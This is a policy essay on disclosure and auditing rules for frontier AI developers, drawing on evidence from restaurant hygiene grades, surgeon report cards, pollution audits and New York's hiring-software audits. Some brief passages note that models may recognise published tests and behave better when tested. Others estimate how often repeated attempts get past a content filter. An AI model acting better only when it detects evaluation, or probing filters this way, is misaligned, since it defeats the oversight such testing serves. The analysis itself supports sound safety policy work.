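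Compulsory disclosure can itself do harm. Jovanovic showed that it is wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, the law makes two companies spend 40 points between them to inform customers who were already right on average. The argument for a law is much stronger when strangers bear the risk, as they do with biological weapons. But a duty to publish findings can also discourage companies from looking for them. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose what it found. California runs this risk because it lets AI companies choose their own testing methods. A duty to report in confidence would also discourage companies from looking, though probably less, since fewer people would see a bad result.

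### "Trust but verify"

Newsom's first expert group, whose work led to SB 53, wanted both publication and outside checks, an approach it called "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should draw on developers' expertise, since developers know the most about their own models, but that someone independent has to confirm developers' claims. They generally favor public disclosure but accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. Voluntary disclosure was limited when they wrote. In a 2024 index they cite, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about measures to reduce risk.

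Much of their argument comes from the history of the tobacco industry. By the 1950s, independent researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly emphasized uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The companies successfully lobbied for a mild one-line warning on cigarette packs. In 1998 they settled with state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

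Energy companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change, six months after its own task force heard a Stanford engineer warn that warming could halt world economic growth.

Tobacco and oil companies both had evidence that the public lacked, and a duty to publish it would have made it much harder for them to keep feigning doubt. It's less clear that confidential reporting would have failed. A regulator who had read the tobacco companies' files could have demanded a stronger warning. But weak federal rules on tobacco overrode stronger efforts by the states, so officials might have received the files and done little with them, without anyone else knowing. Bommasani and colleagues are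 careful not to claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

Their case study of the early internet supports acting early more than it supports publication. Researchers were writing openly about weak computer security in the 1970s, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time. Those public warnings weren't enough to prevent the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day in 1988. The group's shorter examples of success, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, involve governments setting binding requirements. California, for example, limits how high a stair can be, which is much stricter than asking builders to publish their own policies. The history therefore supports minimum safety standards at least as well as it supports disclosure, but of the two, SB 53 includes only disclosure.

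*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 10 November, considers how to put the approach into practice. It presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under the law, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

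The Carnegie paper lists choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The choice about detail matters most for publication, because a framework can satisfy the law and still be too vague for an outsider to check. The paper also recommends that California build its evaluation capacity, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law is supposed to include verification already, but lawmakers dropped the audits that would have supplied much of it.

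Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California group and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers works at the state office that receives companies' confidential reports.

On 18 November 2026, a second panel convened by Newsom went further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a federal version that would hold each company's published framework to minimum federal standards, require independent checks and give the government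 a view into AI development (ARI, 2026). Readers could then compare a framework with an outside standard as well as with the company's conduct. Neither proposal is law yet.

### The case for confidential scrutiny

Some of the most useful evidence about a model's safety is too sensitive to publish, and most readers couldn't interpret it anyway. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to ulcer research. An expert with full access can inspect logs, ask follow-up questions and rerun a test, while a member of the public sees only what the company chose to write. Companies may also be more candid with a reader who is neither a competitor nor likely to sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose audits partly because they think public transparency isn't enough on its own. One good auditor with access could easily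 be more useful for checking promises and finding errors than thousands of people reading a summary.

The public needs some way to tell whether an auditor is good. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to rate generously. Vehicle inspectors may pass a car that fails its emissions test because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. Competition between inspectors can make this worse by letting customers shop around. Reputation is a slow remedy, since it can take years to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate favor. Many local motor vehicle departments test their inspectors anonymously, but the departments need oversight too.

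AI auditors face similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Regulators can also fail because of understaffing or lobbying, and secrecy makes their failures harder to notice.

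Publishing the company's promise and the auditor's conclusion would provide a partial check without exposing the sensitive evidence. Suppose an auditor certifies that a company's filters work, and a journalist later gets past them easily. If the conclusion is public, the journalist can show that the auditor was wrong. Otherwise, the journalist can report that the filters failed but won't know that anyone had vouched for them.

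Publishing an auditor's conflicts of interest may help less than it seems to. Dranove and Jin cite researchers who argue that people don't discount advice from a conflicted source as much as they should, while advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel free to exaggerate. As a more direct remedy, Newsom's second panel recommended that California license auditors and consider having state officials assign them to companies. Auditors would then depend less on the companies for work and more on the state, so the public would need to see how officials made those assignments.

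## Does compulsory publication change behaviour?

Disclosure laws have changed behaviour in several industries, though not always as lawmakers hoped. After Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, their inspection scores rose. When New York published death rates for surgeons' patients, surgeons began to avoid some of the patients who most needed them. Very few New York City employers posted the audits of hiring software that a city law has required since 2023. The differences between these cases help show what a disclosure law for frontier AI would need to work.

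### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. From 16 January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the card, and display was voluntary until a city required it.

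Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this staggered start to measure the cards' effect. They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and tax records showing the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. The average score rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but changes in the scoring rules explain more of the rise than the cards do. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie found that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

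Customers gave restaurants a reason to improve. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Voluntary display of the cards raised scores by 3.25 points, almost as much as compulsory display. This fits the theory that good sellers choose to disclose and customers then suspect those who don't. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for compulsory display, which most of the remaining cities introduced within a year.

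Higher scores could also have meant that inspectors had become more generous, now that a low grade could drive customers away. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. They compared the trend in Los Angeles with that in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. The cards appeared to have cut food-related admissions by about 20%.

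That famous result was probably wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and then fell. The original data began in 1995, so they included much of the fall but not the outbreak. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading and found almost the same "effect".

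In a reply published alongside the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, because illness started to fall years before the cards appeared.

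Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study. Officials or commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the illness result, it is harder to rule out that scores rose partly because inspectors graded generously. The website Transparency Policy reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

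Later evidence from San Francisco supports the finding that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

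### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Leslie doubted that grades would work everywhere. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria, even if the criteria were poor. American heart surgeons had already done something similar.

New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking hard cases. But surgeons can see differences between patients that a database does not record. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic when one has a much more severe case, and a surgeon who operates only on the milder one gains an advantage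 that the adjustment does not correct for.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons were choosing patients this way. It compared changes among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states from 1987 to 1994. Hospitals can hardly select heart attack patients, because they arrive as emergencies, but a surgeon can usually decline to perform a bypass. If publication led surgeons to choose healthier patients, bypass patients would become healthier while heart attack patients would not.

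That is what happened. Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7–5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but the entire increase was among those who were less ill. Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%.

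Publication had some benefits. Teaching hospitals took on more of the severe cases, and healthier patients did slightly better. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

Most of the earlier studies that found New York's report cards dramatically improved care had looked only at patients who received surgery. The death rate in that group falls when surgeons stop operating on the sickest patients, even if more of the people they turn away die. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

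Their data end in 1994, too early to show whether surgeons improved in the long run. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog, concluded from this research and a later study that only public report cards improve quality or affect which patients surgeons accept. If that is right, publishing report cards both leads surgeons to improve and tempts them to game the figures.

### Changing who pays the auditor

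In the Indian state of Gujarat, a change in auditors' incentives reduced pollution without any publication. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire auditors who measure their emissions in three seasons a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific or engineering qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

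Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work;
- a second team made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20% chance of checking any given reading;
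- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, presumably because very low ones would have looked more suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from their incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

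The plants with more honest auditors then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Plants had good reason to cut pollution because the regulator could close them and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Still, the experiment is the strongest evidence here that better auditing changes what companies do. It also supports confidential reporting, provided the reports are honest and the regulator acts on them.

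### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

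In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers and notices for 13.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit, and each judges for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

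Some employers probably withheld their audits deliberately. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination, which can cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The audits that Wright and colleagues found had suspiciously good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

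A larger collection looked less flattering. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. But the audits were a poor guide to how employers really hired:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants had belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, 28% could have been.
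- Some auditors used invented data, including scores from a random number generator.
- Some audits pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how the software performed at the company that posted the results.
- Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which made it hard to follow changes over time.

Much of this was legal. As Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

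Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants who do not know that software rejected them cannot complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one. Failure to disclose is the most important violation of a disclosure law, and the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

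The city has promised to improve enforcement, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors under the law. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the agency now has a more aggressive commissioner and more money and staff. Not publishing an audit may therefore become riskier.

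The law changed some behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

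### Public comparisons of AI companies

Publicity has sometimes improved AI products without a law. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software was wrong for 21–35% of darker-skinned women but for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 2–17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that naming them and giving them all the same test helped.

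The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, has had less lasting success. It scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models and what happens after release, so it measures openness rather than safety. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies directly for information. It fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the questions and the companies covered had changed. IBM scored 95 that year and xAI scored 14. A company can ignore a low score if its customers do not care.

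### How far the conditions for success hold in frontier AI

Restaurant grades were easy to compare because inspectors deducted the same points for the same fault everywhere, such as three points for evidence of cockroaches. AI developers choose their own tests and capability thresholds, as the state laws allow, so readers cannot rank companies by their transparency reports the way diners can rank restaurants by their grades. Common tests would help, and the baseline standards that Newsom's second panel recommended could include them.

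Readers of AI disclosures also have less power than diners, who can eat next door if they see a C in a restaurant window. People who were never an AI company's customers cannot take their business elsewhere. A regulator with strong enough powers can act on the public's behalf, as in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant that broke pollution limits. California has only modest fines and no comparable limit on risk to enforce.

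AI companies will find it harder than New York's employers to avoid publishing. The state laws apply above fixed levels of computing power and revenue, so a company cannot escape them by describing its product differently. If a large developer has no framework on its website, anyone can see that it has broken California's law. As in New York, however, readers cannot tell why something is missing. If a test does not appear in the published documents, the company may have skipped it, or run it and left it out. A company that fears lawsuits may also risk a fine rather than publish damaging evidence.

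Each developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, as audited companies did under Gujarat's old system. The yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms have the same weakness. Illinois has rules on conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. Gujarat's qualification rules and limits on repeat work did not prevent false reports. Illinois could copy Gujarat's more successful arrangement by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team recheck some of their work. The shortage of qualified auditors would make that harder than it was in Gujarat.

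Tests of dangerous abilities are also easy to game. A developer can, for instance, skip a test on which its model might look dangerous, just as the surgeons avoided patients likely to hurt their records. Dranove and colleagues uncovered the surgeons' behaviour by counting the patients who never had surgery. The equivalent for AI would be a list of every dangerous-capability test a company planned or ran, including those it abandoned. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, so the public may never see such a list.

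It will be hard to tell whether any of these laws prevents disasters. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues realized that hospital admissions vary too much for researchers to reliably detect even a 20% fall. Catastrophes caused by AI should be far rarer than food poisoning, so researchers will have to judge disclosure laws mainly by whether companies' safeguards improve.

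## What can a published document give away?

A risk report detailed enough for a biologist to spot a flawed test may also help someone steal, misuse or copy the model. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls this an information hazard, meaning a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A more accurate report is more useful to every reader, including people the company doesn't want to help.

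### Who could use the information?

People who want to misuse a model would benefit from knowing how its safeguards work and where they fail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of detail that a company could give outside evaluators. The lowest level is a general list of the company's safeguards and the kinds of incident it tracks. The middle level adds the design of its filters and their error rates. The highest level includes the filters themselves and the data used for safety training. This level allows the most thorough testing, but if the material leaked, an attacker could practise attacks on a private copy without the company noticing.

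According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a company could expose weaknesses by describing how it protects its model weights from theft, monitors internal use or stress-tests its filters. Theft is worse than a broken filter because the company can't recall stolen weights, and the thief can run them without its monitoring. As a compromise, the paper proposes giving the public short statements, such as Anthropic's remark that its staff widely used the Mythos model late in its development, and telling trusted outsiders which processes the models work in and how much autonomy they have.

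People seeking weapons could learn from a published document which routes are worth trying. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, a general idea from which a capable person can work out the rest. A sensible company would not publish weapon instructions in a system card, so a third type matters more here, the attention hazard, in which pointing to information adds risk even if it is already known. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for an effective one. A company that reports where its model helped novices most shortens that search, even if every fact involved was already public. Bostrom points out that when defenders focus well on their greatest vulnerabilities, they produce the conclusions most useful to an adversary.

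The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, puts the research question and the general area of biology in the public tier of its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, because they pose minimal information or attention hazards. The right tier can also depend on the result. A large effect on one task can be more sensitive than a finding that the model gave no help, because it might show someone what to use the model for.

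Competitors could learn how a company trains its models and at what scale. A safety argument sometimes has to include such details, for instance to show that training did not reward a model for hiding its reasoning. This mainly hurts the company that publishes. The public may even benefit if rivals copy a better safeguard, but would be worse off if the details helped a careless company build a dangerous model sooner.

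Published documents may also reach AI models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of public text, which can include system cards and outside reviews. A model that had learned what a test looks like might recognise it and behave better than usual. It is unclear how much published reports contribute to this. A company can remove such documents from its own training data, but not from other developers' data. It can reduce the problem by publishing the kinds of behaviour it tests for and withholding the exact test questions. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

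### Admissions and candour

Courts and regulators may use what a company admits. If a risk report mentions that staff had doubts about a filter, a victim's lawyer could quote it after an attack. The public may well want courts to have that evidence, but the prospect of lawyers reading it does harm if it leads staff to stop recording their doubts.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on the subject thought that companies without protection from liability may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand the risks. They suggested safe harbors, which are legal promises not to penalise a company for what it discloses under set conditions. The conditions matter because a safe harbor that was too generous would let a company escape responsibility by confessing.

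The US Federal Reserve accidentally ran something close to an experiment on candour. Staff had taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee since the 1970s, and members believed the staff erased the tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts of every taped meeting. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

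Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said before and after the change. Meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth and more numbers. Changes in the economy could also have altered the discussion, so the researchers compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with experienced ones. In the part of the meeting that members prepare for, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics. In the more spontaneous policy debate, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

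Greenspan was therefore partly right. But newer members also gained influence, since their colleagues, especially Greenspan, began to take up their topics more often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably mattered at least as much as the loss of dissent.

A risk report is a prepared document, so publishing it might encourage careful work in the same way. The internal argument that precedes it is more like the Fed's policy debate, where publication discouraged dissent. This is a reason to publish the finished report but keep the drafts and meeting notes private. The comparison has limits. Fed members worried about their reputations, while an AI company also has to worry about lawsuits, and its report may appear within weeks.

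### When does secrecy protect anyone?

People who design codes tend to distrust systems that rely on a secret design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher's design must not need to be secret, so that it would do no harm if the enemy captured it. Only the key has to stay secret, because users can change a key far more easily than they can replace a whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

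An AI company that followed the principle would build filters that still worked when attackers understood them, and would keep secret only small things it could easily change, such as passwords and test questions. Current filters are much weaker than a good cipher. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that filters miss a measurable share of harmful requests and that confidence in them falls as attack techniques improve. The principle is a good goal for AI safeguards, but a company whose filters fall short of it can't safely publish everything about them.

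In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why military planners, who have always relied on hidden defences, disagree with programmers about secrecy. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder, but later intruders will hear about it and walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare and risky, and when attackers learn little from each attempt or can't tell each other what they learned. It usually protects software less well, because an attacker can try thousands of times from a safe distance and post the result online.

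By this reasoning, a company gains little by hiding the general behaviour of a filter that anyone with an account can probe. Hiding it can help more if the company closes the accounts of people who keep probing, since each attempt then risks the loss of an account. Hiding how the company guards its model weights should help more, because a serious attempt to steal them is difficult and a failed one may alert the company.

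Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which intruders can pass many times without learning that it is there. A system that watches for suspicious behaviour, by users or by the model itself, is more like the camera. It can stay secret through repeated attacks, so publishing how it works would give away more than publishing a defence like the pit.

In a 2004 article, Swire set out two separate questions: how much disclosure helps attackers, and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations, which Swire named after typical cases. Applied to AI, they look like this:

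| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | "Public domain": a model's release date | "Open source": the method of a safety test that outside scientists could improve |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | "Military": how a company guards its weights | "Information sharing": a flaw that several companies' models have in common |

The last combination is the hardest, since both silence and publication do harm. The natural solution is to tell the defenders privately, which works if the company knows who they are and can reach them without the information leaking. Swire thought disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, no channel reaches only them, and no one has the authority to order a fix. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so warning them privately is more practical than warning millions of software users.

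Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised a draft of the article but noted that the model rates its factors only as high or low, without numbers. Two careful people could therefore classify the same fact differently.

### Who learns something new?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) looked more closely at what attackers and defenders can do with new information. It appeared after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from software security, saying that bad actors would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Two master's students published a replica to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile.

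Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication doesn't help attackers who already have the information, could easily discover it, or can't understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are in what the authors call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the information but not to find it themselves. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a risk because a hostile government could work everything out alone, since many less capable groups could not.

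Each part of a publication is most useful to people who can use it but couldn't easily have produced it themselves. A scientific insight helps strong researchers who hadn't quite reached it, working code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who can't afford the computing power to train a model. A risk report usually contains no code or weights, so the least skilled attackers can't use it, but a skilled team might benefit from one sentence about a weakness.

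Defenders benefit from published information only if they can act on it. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to everyone over the internet, but flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

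Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will often harm security more than it helps, and will do so more often than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch like a software flaw. Knowledge about defence can also help attackers. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards.

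This argument is mainly about research that helps people build or use AI. A description of a company's own safeguards is often closer to the software case, because the company can fix a filter on its own servers and protect every user at once. It can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Testing one item at a time

These theories suggest four questions to ask about each fact in a document:

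- What does a hostile reader already know?
- How much effort would the fact save that reader?
- Can anyone fix the weakness, and how soon?
- Who else would benefit from knowing?

A hypothetical company has a capability threshold that requires it to add safeguards if its model doubles the rate at which novices complete a biology exercise. In the company's own tests, its filters miss 2% of dangerous requests. One of its testers has found a way around those filters that still works.

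| | Capability threshold | Overall failure rate | Unfixed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Little, but an attacker has no use for it | Roughly, to anyone who tries the filters often enough | Probably not |
| Effort saved | Almost none | Little | Perhaps the whole search |
| Fix | There is no weakness to fix | Gradual improvement | Possibly days on the company's servers; perhaps never for downloaded weights |
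| Others who benefit | Anyone who wants to hold the company to its promise | Customers, regulators and researchers | The company, and others whose models share the flaw |
| Reasonable choice | Publish | Publish the overall figure | Publish the details after a fix |

The threshold is safe to publish as long as it stays general. If it named the weapon-making step that novices find hardest, it would become an attention hazard, and the company should describe that step more vaguely. The company should also keep the exercise itself private, so that future models don't learn the answers.

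A failure rate means little unless readers also know what happens after a request is blocked. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success and the company did nothing about blocked requests, someone who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closed an account after three blocked requests, the chance for each account would be about 6%. Publishing both the failure rate and the account policy would let outsiders judge the safeguard much better, and a determined attacker could discover both by experiment anyway. Publishing failure rates by subject is more dangerous. If the filters missed 1% of requests on most subjects but 15% on one, attackers would know where to start. The company could give the breakdown to a regulator or auditor and publish only the average, but it should then tell readers that performance varies widely, or the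 average will mislead them.

The case for delay is clearest for the flaw, because the company can publish the details later but can't withdraw them once they are public. In computer security, it is long-standing practice to tell the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Meanwhile, the company could disclose that it knows of a serious flaw, how the flaw affects its estimate of risk and when it expects a fix. Even this carries some risk, because knowing that there is a way past the safeguard may encourage people to look for it. Bostrom observes that merely showing something is possible can help others repeat it. The benefit to readers is greater, since without the warning they would trust a safeguard that doesn't work.

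Waiting makes less sense if the company has no prospect of a fix. The method should probably stay secret, but the public then needs to know that the safeguard is unreliable, and the company may have to restrict the model. Otherwise, the company could indefinitely keep selling the model using a safety claim it knows is false.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a company may as well publish something because a rival soon will. They recommend that a company ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every company could justify publishing by pointing to the next one.

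### Has publication caused harm?

The research cited here contains warnings about what could happen, but no documented case in which a published AI framework, system card, external review or audit led to an attack, a theft or a weapon.

This absence is only mildly reassuring. These documents are a few years old at most, and attackers rarely reveal what they read. Companies also remove the most sensitive passages before publication. The record so far therefore gives some support to publishing redacted documents, but no evidence about what would happen if companies published everything.

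The evidence from software is better, though still limited. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that became fully public with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the potential targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers chose times when security staff were busy.

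An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, said that data on attacks resulting from disclosure was rare. The main exception it cited was a finding that total attacks grow roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the attacks in the first 100 days would come in the first 25. A company that took a month to repair a flaw after publishing it would miss much of the period when the repair was most useful.

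These studies are about specific software flaws, so they are most relevant to the third invented example. We can learn little from them about thresholds or average failure rates, which contain nothing an attacker could run.

### Is "security" a pretext?

Security is a convenient reason for a company to withhold information, because outsiders can't check the claim without seeing what was withheld. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, so they naturally see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger, even in purely military terms.

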